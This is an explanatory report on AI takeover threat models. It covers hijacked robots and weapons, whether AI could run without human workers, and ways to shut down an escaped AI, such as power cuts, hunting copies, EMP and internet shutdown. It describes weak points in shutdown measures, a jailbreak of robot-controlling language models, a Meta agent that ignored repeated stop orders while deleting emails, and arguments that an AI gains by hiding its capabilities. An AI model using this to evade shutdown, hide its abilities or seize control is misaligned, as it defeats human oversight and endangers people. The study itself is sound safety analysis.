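Dexterity matters much less for hurting people than for repairing a power station, since even a car can hit someone. A clumsy humanoid can also be dangerous, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking one. It puts a lot of energy into its legs to keep its balance, and if it falls, they can swing hard into anyone nearby. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy for the same movements.

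### Machines that already take orders from a distance

Cars are the most worrying civilian machines because they are heavy, fast and constantly near people. Remote staff watch driverless taxis and, as Brooks notes, occasionally send them control inputs. Manufacturers can also change the software in many modern cars over a mobile connection.

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used such a connection to take over a Jeep from miles away while a journalist drove it on an American motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles over the flaw. The researchers could disable the Jeep's transmission at speed but could steer it only in reverse. A driverless car might give an intruder much more control, because its software already controls the steering at every speed.

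A fleet can also cause trouble when nobody has attacked it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams.

Owners control most small drones by radio from a handheld controller or a phone, and install updates from the internet. Some drones have software that stops them from flying near airports, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced many of these blocks in the United States with warnings. A small drone can follow someone or crash into something. Its battery usually lasts well under an hour, so an AI could keep using it only if someone recharged it.

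Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses and uses an AI model to direct their traffic. An intruder who controlled them could stop deliveries across a country, but most of these robots do little more than move goods around a closed building.

Household robots are weaker but have more access to people's private lives. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse at their owners through the speakers. In 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1, that could let an infected robot infect others within Bluetooth range without human help. Bluetooth's range is short, so an infection would spread slowly between homes but could spread quickly through a warehouse full of the same model.

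### Weapons that can choose targets

An AI that took over an autonomous weapon could do harm without adapting it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike on their own have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely. Armies have reason to want such drones because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that finds its own target can go on without the link, but a person would need that link to call it back.

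The United States plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes its purpose as advancing autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed services.

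A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, and gives it the job of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

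A single headquarters can use several computer networks, and the announced plans do not put every drone under a single program. But an army that buys cheap drones in large numbers will probably buy many with the same parts and software, and a flaw in those would affect every drone that has them.

An escaped AI would first have to break into guarded networks, and crews would still have to arm and launch most of the machines. Military networks have had weak points before. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that insurgents in Iraq had used cheap software to watch live video from American drones, because the military had not encrypted the signal. The insurgents had no control over the drones.

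Governments have discussed rules for AI weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop rules by 2028 but did not commit to making them binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused the word "negotiate", so the final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Consensus means any country can block the result.

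A treaty would bind governments rather than an escaped AI, but it could still help indirectly. If it required a person to approve each strike, an AI that wanted to use the weapon would have to deceive that person or bypass the approval. But the American command is due to begin work before the talks are due to end.

### RAND's robot catastrophe

The fullest account of what hijacked robots could do is *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It describes cars, drones and household and business robots as "the arms and legs of a cyber-physical body" whose brain could eventually be an AI. It calls a hijacked robot an insider threat because the robot is already in the home or factory where it can do harm. An attacker who found a flaw common to many robots could use them all at once.

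They set out how bad this could get for three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
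| Hostile state | Threats to leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

The table has no row for an AI that acts for itself, though Vermeer and colleagues mention one elsewhere as an attacker that might do as much as a hostile state. Their paper is therefore mostly about misuse, and it leaves open how an escaped AI would get the planning and patience that a state brings to such an attack. A state that hijacked robots could also fall back on its army and territory.

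In their most detailed example, someone uses robots, driverless vehicles and drones to attack fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles and driverless trains keep the emergency services out. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports account for a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs could take a long time if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

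That last problem is the most original part of the scenario. A port that relied on robots might have no workers who could take over by hand, as crews in Ukraine did in 2015 when they closed circuit breakers manually. But a single flaw would be unlikely to give the attacker control of all the trains, cars and drones, because they come from different manufacturers and run different software.

### One software update away?

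Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An update can reach millions of machines very fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The crashes were an accident, though, and making a machine carry out a plan takes far more skill than making it crash.

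Manufacturers can protect updates with a digital signature, so that a machine rejects software from anyone else. This protection fails if an attacker gets into the manufacturer's systems. In 2020 it emerged that Russian spies had hidden their code in signed updates from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers had installed them. The spies broke further into only a small share of those networks because each intrusion took work, but many instances of an AI could do much more of that work.

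Variety among robots limits the damage. Suppose 20 manufacturers had each made an equal share of 10 million robots:

10,000,000 ÷ 20 = 500,000

An attacker who broke into one manufacturer's systems would reach half a million robots, only 5 per cent of the total. That share would be much higher if many manufacturers bought the same AI model from one supplier, as Google and its rivals hope they will.

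A careful manufacturer might also send an update to 1 per cent of its robots first and watch them for a day. If it had half a million robots, only 5,000 would be affected if the new software misbehaved immediately. This precaution would give no protection if the software ran normally for a month before misbehaving.

The update also can't change a robot's body. A superintelligence controlling a robot vacuum cleaner could use its camera to see inside somebody's home, but the machine could still only move around and vacuum. An update also can't recharge a drone or move a parked car past a locked gate before the attack begins.

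RAND's warning is therefore plausible today for a single large fleet of self-driving cars. It is not yet true of millions of general-purpose robots, because such fleets do not exist and laboratory robots still fail most unfamiliar jobs. Its accuracy as a forecast depends on whether robots become more capable faster than their makers secure them.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that an attacker may be able to send a future robot malicious instructions instead of updating it with malicious code. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did this with three systems that used language models to control robots, one of them a simulated self-driving car. They found wordings that got every system to agree to harmful tasks it was supposed to refuse. Signing the software does not prevent this, because the attack does not change the software.

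### Which safeguards would hold?

The simplest safeguard in Vermeer and colleagues' paper is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. A gardening robot could have a low top speed, and one that lifts elderly people could have a weak grip. A robot that never handles objects doesn't need arms. This works well against a hijacker if the limits are physical, since someone who takes over the software can raise a speed setting but can't fit a stronger motor.

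They also want robots to install updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, and to accept wireless messages only from authorised people over an encrypted channel. These rules would stop someone taking over a drone in flight with a false update, but not an intruder who planted one at the manufacturer, because that update would arrive through the authorised charging station. Anyone who stole the encrypted channel's keys could also use it to send messages to the robots.

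Other proposals include radio beacons that signal robots to keep away from refineries, and a shutdown mode that guides a faulty drone to a place where it can land or crash without hurting anyone. Both work only if the robot still follows commands. Gemini Robotics 2, like Palisade's robot dog, depends on software to stop, because its planning model has to detect people and stop the robot. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors would be harder to defeat, but using it on a drone above a crowd could make the drone fall on people.

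Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move freely, have skilled hands and carry enough computing power to run a strong AI. They suggest banning or restricting these robots in sensitive places, and banning armed versions for all civilian use. They also suggest using narrower systems instead of strong AI in the software that directly controls mobile robots, and requiring a person's approval before an AI can write or install that software.

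But Google and its rivals, including OpenAI and Nvidia, all want a single model that can run any robot, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The versatility that makes a general-purpose robot more valuable to its owner also makes it more valuable to a hijacker. Vermeer and colleagues accept this, and find few restrictions that would not reduce economic growth. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, because criminals would ignore them and honest companies might follow the wording without serving the purpose.

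They are particularly concerned that Chinese companies could supply most of America's robots, which would let China spy or carry out sabotage on a large scale. In July 2026 the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, The Next Web reports, citing Axios. The ban would make it harder for the Chinese government to use a manufacturer against American owners, but it would not address flaws in American robots or the Chinese robots people have already bought.

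## Could an AI keep itself running without people?

No existing AI could keep itself running without people. Even one that had hijacked every robot and vehicle in the world would still need people to make its chips, repair its buildings and operate the power stations. Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that people could lose this way but the AI would not win, because in a society like today's "murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI as well.

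In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, used this objection to define a milestone. By her definition, an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Intelligence alone is not enough, because if people were still doing the repairs at power stations when they died, even a very capable AI might be unable to build robots fast enough to keep the power grid running.

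### What would fail first

Without people, electricity would probably fail first, within about a day. The most detailed estimate comes from a question-and-answer column, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, in which Una drew on months spent in power-station control rooms to judge how long each kind of plant would run unattended.

| Power plant | What stops it | Time it would run unattended |
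|---|---|---|
| Coal | Bunkers run low, and alarms need an operator every 1 to 3 hours | 12 to 18 hours |
| Natural gas | Pipelines lose pressure | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | A fault requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment fails | Days or weeks |

The grid would fail before many of the plants would have stopped on their own, because losing a few plants can bring down the rest. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 North American power plants went down within hours, even though people were working to contain it. Una guessed that with nobody at work, most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24 hours. The column is informal and dates from when coal supplied half of America's electricity. National Geographic also predicted that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day, but said a well-designed microgrid (a small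 local network with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls) could keep running with little human help.

An AI that had prepared could therefore keep some sites running for longer. It could cut off whole districts and split the remaining plants into separate small networks, as Una expected human operators to do if they had some warning. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more, but refuelling them takes many specialists. Abandoned reactors would also become dangerous. Quartz's *What happens to Earth without humans* estimates that they would start to overheat within one to two weeks, after their backup generators ran out of fuel.

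Data centres often have generators too, but somebody has to deliver the fuel. The batteries in telephone and internet facilities last four to eight hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022), so copies of an AI at different sites could lose contact on the first day. The equipment also needs constant repair. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that rapid swings in the power AI uses are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than their owners expected.

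Chips would last longest. AI Impacts estimates that an AI processor works for about five to seven years. If an AI ran on 6 million processors and each lasted six years, it would need a million new ones every year to stay the same size. It could delay this by storing spares or running fewer copies, but eventually it would need a chip factory.

Chipmaking is the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists several stages of it that depend on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest patterns, Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. New ways of making chips might avoid some of these companies, but *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that such methods have historically taken decades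 to mature.

### How many people does an AI need?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count. These people include engineers, miners in Chile, and workers who climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Much of this work is scattered, so an AI could not gather everyone it needed in one place.

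| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Best single guess | Under 10 years | About 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10 to 20% |

Lee expects most automation to stop just short of replacing people. For most jobs, a simple robot fixed to the floor can do 95 to 99 per cent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts and repairs it. He also doubts that robots will soon be durable enough. A humanoid that must return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a person who can work for 30 years. Six years earlier, he had written about a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

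He asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects a capable enough AI to work from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This could succeed, but an advanced chip takes months to make, so some mistakes would take a long time to show up.

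Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than their hardware. Language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, after training on a very broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to arrive suddenly and together in a similar way. Her forecast depends on AI becoming much better, whereas the companies in Lee's examples had to rely on ordinary engineers. But self-sufficiency requires every necessary step to work without people, including those that nobody has much commercial reason to automate. Cotra is relying on general-purpose robots to handle these steps, and the best robots of 2026 still fail at most unfamiliar household jobs.

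### Three stages of an industrial explosion

If machines could do all the work in the chain, they could also build more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and the AI tells each of them how to do the job better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers, triple it again through better-run firms, and double it once more as office workers moved into manual jobs:

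2 × 3 × 2 = 12

The rounded estimate is about ten times today's physical output. At this stage the AI would depend on people for physical work as much as ever, and more people would do manual work than now.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories run by robots make the parts for more robots and factories. The system of factories would copy itself as a whole, and the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. One of the two calculations behind this estimate uses American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If all of that output were reinvested, the buildings and machines would double in roughly two years, or faster if AI ran the factories better. The doublings would speed up as robots became cheaper to make.

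The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things and copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the doubling time could fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This is much more speculative than the second stage, because although animals prove that complicated things can reproduce quickly, an AI's machines would also have to make computer chips.

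Davidson and Hadshar call their note *The Industrial Explosion* rough. Some commenters on its LessWrong copy thought the pace it describes was far too slow for a superintelligence, which might go straight to nanotechnology. Others objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar, and that a solar panel takes time to collect enough energy to make another panel.

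### Binder's calculation

Binder tested the second stage against data on what industries use. He took the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and its tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and every industry had to supply what the others needed.

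A much simpler economy shows how the calculation works. Suppose 100 machines make 80 new machines a year, and 10 wear out. If all the new machines stay in the economy, it has 170 after a year, and the number doubles in about 16 months. If people take half of the 70 extra machines for their own use, the economy grows by 35 per cent a year and takes about 28 months to double. Today's economy cannot grow this fast, because new factories would have nobody to staff them.

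Binder finds that real industries could double their output roughly every year, or every 20 months if they reinvested only half of it. The calculation assumes that:

- AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can control machines as well as people can;
- robots and computers take over every job in production;
- production methods stay as they were in 2017;
- in the central case, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night.

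At that price a robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder's technical account, adds the costs one at a time. These are the doubling times with factories staffed around the clock but still stopping for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
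| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| Plus construction delays | 14 months |
| Plus consumption by people | 26 months |

Binder writes in his essay for general readers that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting the growth rate. But his technical figures show the doubling time rising from about 11 months to 18, which is still very fast but significantly slower.

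The technical account also answers the objection about raw materials. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little harm. Oil is the exception, because growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining supply. Binder expects a switch to solar or nuclear power to lengthen the doubling time towards two years, but *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates that production methods adapted to robots could cut it to between four and eight months.

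None of this would happen in the first year. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at full speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* therefore models the changeover, holding people's living standards steady. With realistic delays and levels of investment, electricity and other utilities take about four to five years to double, and then only two or three more to double again.

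Binder's calculation is good evidence that materials and machinery would not prevent rapid growth. It can't show that AI will become self-sufficient, because it assumes full automation. Lee could accept every number in it and still think people will be repairing robots in 2060. The tables also record how much chipmakers spend on equipment, but they don't show that only one company can supply some of it, or how long a newcomer would take to learn to use it.

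Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a sensible argument about growth, but it does not show that an AI could keep itself running without people. An economy that was 95 per cent automated might be enormous and still stop if the people doing the last 5 per cent died.

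### How many robots could factories make?

Epoch AI approached the same question from the other end, by asking how quickly today's factories could make more robots. In April 2026 it estimated production in 2025 as follows:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
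| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Doubling every six months would quadruple humanoid production in a year, bringing it to 64,000 robots in 2026. Shipments are roughly on course for that. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The investment bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

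Other counts for the same six months differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two, 19,100 for the whole world and more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report with a figure of over 40,000. Industry groups have a reason to prefer high numbers. Humanoids are still very rare by any of these counts. Epoch AI warns that the recent growth may not last, because most buyers have wanted them for research or marketing.

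The first shortage would be of reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one particular type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000

Existing suppliers could therefore make enough of these gearboxes for about half a million humanoids a year, but only if nobody else bought any. Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand, because the gearboxes are much easier to make than chips. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China if cost were not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months.

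Epoch AI then supposed that robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. It concluded that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year if suppliers expanded aggressively, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In this forecast, ordinary engineers and workers run everything, and robots do not yet help build robots. The forecast covers the years before Binder's explosion could get going, so slow production at first would not contradict his later growth rates.

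These rates can be compared with Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs. Suppose the true number is 30 million, each working 40 hours a week, and a robot as skilled as a person works all 168 hours:

30,000,000 × 40 ÷ 168 = about 7 million robots

Factories making 5 to 10 million robots a year could produce 7 million in about a year, but at 1.5 million a year they would need almost five years. If each robot lasted only a year, factories would have to make 7 million every year just to replace the broken ones, which is why Lee emphasizes repairs. This calculation favors the AI because it assumes that robots have human skills and never need to be in two places at once. But it suggests that if robots did become skilled and durable, producing enough of them might take years rather than decades.

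### Reasons to wait

An AI with long-term goals that still needed people would have good reason not to kill them. It could wait, cooperate, or find some way to keep them working while machines took over their jobs. AI Impacts argues that such an AI would first have to test whether it could run the whole supply chain by itself, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying. This is true of a secret test, but Cotra expects companies to race to automate these industries anyway, so an AI might only have to do the work its owners gave it.

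A reader of the AI Impacts article complained that it makes no attempt to work out how an AI could solve these problems. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time after seizing power, but thought the interesting question was how long.

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a model in which AI systems compete to spread and people restore them after breakdowns. In the model, helping people benefits an AI only if people can tell which systems have helped them and restore those first. If AI cannot restore itself at all, it never drives the human population to zero, because a shrinking population leaves it more exposed to breakdowns. This protection disappears as AI becomes able to repair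 itself.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches the hopeful conclusion that even a hostile AI that people cannot escape would do better by taking only part of what they produce. If it took everything, they would have no reason to produce more than they needed to survive. This would give people little safety, and only for as long as the AI wants what they make.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when it would run out. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without them. It would then give up at most 1 − *θ* of all resources to keep their help. If AI has made resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/*s* to live as well as they did before. A bargain that leaves them no worse off is possible only if

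1 − *θ* > 1/*s*

and the share is also large enough to keep them working. With *s* at 5, people need 20 per cent of the resources, so the bargain fails once the AI could manage 80 per cent of its output alone. People could lose out well before it became self-sufficient. Even an AI that depended on them completely might, if it bargained hard enough, pay them only what it took to keep them working. Workers whom the AI could easily replace with other workers would have no bargaining power at all.

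Dependence on people also gives an AI a motive to hide what it can do. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a system once they knew how capable it was, even a well-meaning system could gain by seeming weaker, as long as it was unlikely to be caught.

Some dangers could arise before robots can replace human workers. An agent that only has to finish a task this week loses nothing if chip factories close next year, and an AI that misjudged its own abilities might destroy people it still needed. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could knowingly doom itself, as some human murderers do. Governments can oppress populations they depend on, and Cotra adds that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work.

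The number of people an AI needs therefore matters long before it reaches zero. Tens of millions of workers would be hard to coerce and could stop the AI by refusing to work, but if it needed only a few thousand, threats or a group of willing helpers might be enough. Lee thinks a society in which AI makes the decisions and people follow instructions through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient. He expects such a society to need tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse. Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people the whole chain needs now and to track the number as it falls. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is.

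## Could people stop an AI that had escaped?

The usual answer to fears of an escaped AI is that someone can shut it down, and sometimes this works. In early 2026, an AI agent used by Summer Yue, whose job at Meta was to make sure such agents behave as intended, began deleting her emails in bulk. It kept going despite her repeated orders to stop, so she did "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug", according to Fortune (2026).

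Yue knew where the agent was running, had the power to stop it and noticed while it was still at work. In other cases, people may not know which computer an agent is on, the computer's owner may refuse to act, or copies may be running elsewhere by the time anyone notices.

An escaped AI could be hard to find, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. A copy could therefore use smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to spot. In a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, quoted by The Daily Wire, Elon Musk suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the power to the sites running the most powerful AI. He thinks such an AI would be easy to find, because it would need something like 100,000 powerful computers working together, at a site whose heat would be visible from space. This is a fair description of the places where companies train their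 leading models.

### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what American authorities could do. It describes six responses and puts cutting the electricity last, because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who would act | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
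| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut the site off | Network companies | There are many of them, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
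| Cut off grid electricity | Power company, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the AI is using computers abroad |

They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the firm's version and cannot shut it down.

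Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the private companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. In an emergency that threatened the whole country, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but they would be less likely to do so for an agent that was extorting money from hospitals.

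Even a quick order to cut grid power might leave the machines running. Backup power kept data centres going when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that in July the department asked East Coast sites to switch to backup power so that residents would have more electricity for air conditioning.

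Cutting power to many data centres at once could also cause trouble for everyone else on the grid, because power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes how Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand, nearly three times the capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle. Owens wants reliability rules to cover such events.

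Backup power mainly delays a shutdown, because generators need fuel and people can stop the deliveries or go inside and switch off the machines by hand. The delay may still be serious. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

### Finding every copy

Suppose 500 copies of an escaped model are running in different places, and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one. The chance that they stop them all is

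0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.007

If searchers had a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each of 500 copies, they would miss five on average. A second search of the same quality would raise the chance of stopping every copy to about 95 per cent, if the survivors had not multiplied and were no harder to find than the rest. Both assumptions are doubtful, and a copy that survives one search may well have been somewhere nobody thought to look. But five copies can do far less than 500, so even an incomplete search would help a great deal.

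People may also hesitate to switch off a model they need. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule operations and order drugs, and a copy of the same model escapes from another customer. If the developer shuts down every instance it hosts, the hospital loses its scheduling and ordering at once. The developer will want to be very sure before doing this, and the escaped copy will keep working in the meantime.

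### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of hijacked robots, looked only at measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His findings therefore have little relevance to an agent in one rented data centre.

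The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can damage electronics. At its peak the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. A single burst covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of that strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

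150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 nuclear detonations

Covering the 48 contiguous American states would take 50 to 100 explosions. They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how much. Vermeer gives 150 as an extreme example. Attacking only known data centres would take fewer.

Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50, and large data centres may be as well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid than to data centres, and hospitals and water companies need the grid as much as any AI does. To other nuclear powers, the pulse would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond with nuclear weapons of their own.

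A government would also have to be confident that the pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. An AI that relied on the public grid would certainly be harmed, but people could switch off that grid without using nuclear weapons. An AI with shielded machines of its own might survive, while people lost the computers and telephones they needed to fight it. Vermeer doubts that the pulse is a viable option, and thinks cutting the power at the AI's location would probably be better if people knew where it was.

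His second option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. He considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop directing traffic, but the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Addresses.** Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of them are American. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day.
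- **Cables.** Workers could disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. This would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement, and would probably only slow the traffic.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial control systems. At best, it would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to remove the AI and organise that work without the internet.

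The third option is to use specialised AI against the escaped one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the escaped one. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent. That independence might make it hard to control, and if it failed badly, people could have two rogue AIs to deal with.

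Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options. They could start with the AI tools, then restrict the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and use the pulse only as a last resort. He thinks even this might not be enough, and concludes that countries should plan together in advance and that prevention matters most.

This result is discouraging, but it depends heavily on Vermeer's assumptions that the AI is already almost everywhere and that one country has to act alone with little warning. If several governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, or if the AI had reached only a few sites, governments could use many of the local measures that he set aside.

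### A rehearsal in two turns

RAND has also tested how officials might reason in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025, for two hours each time. The 50 players took the parts of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen of them were current or former government officials and staff, and the rest were mostly analysts.

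In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and get ready for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
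| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be costly.

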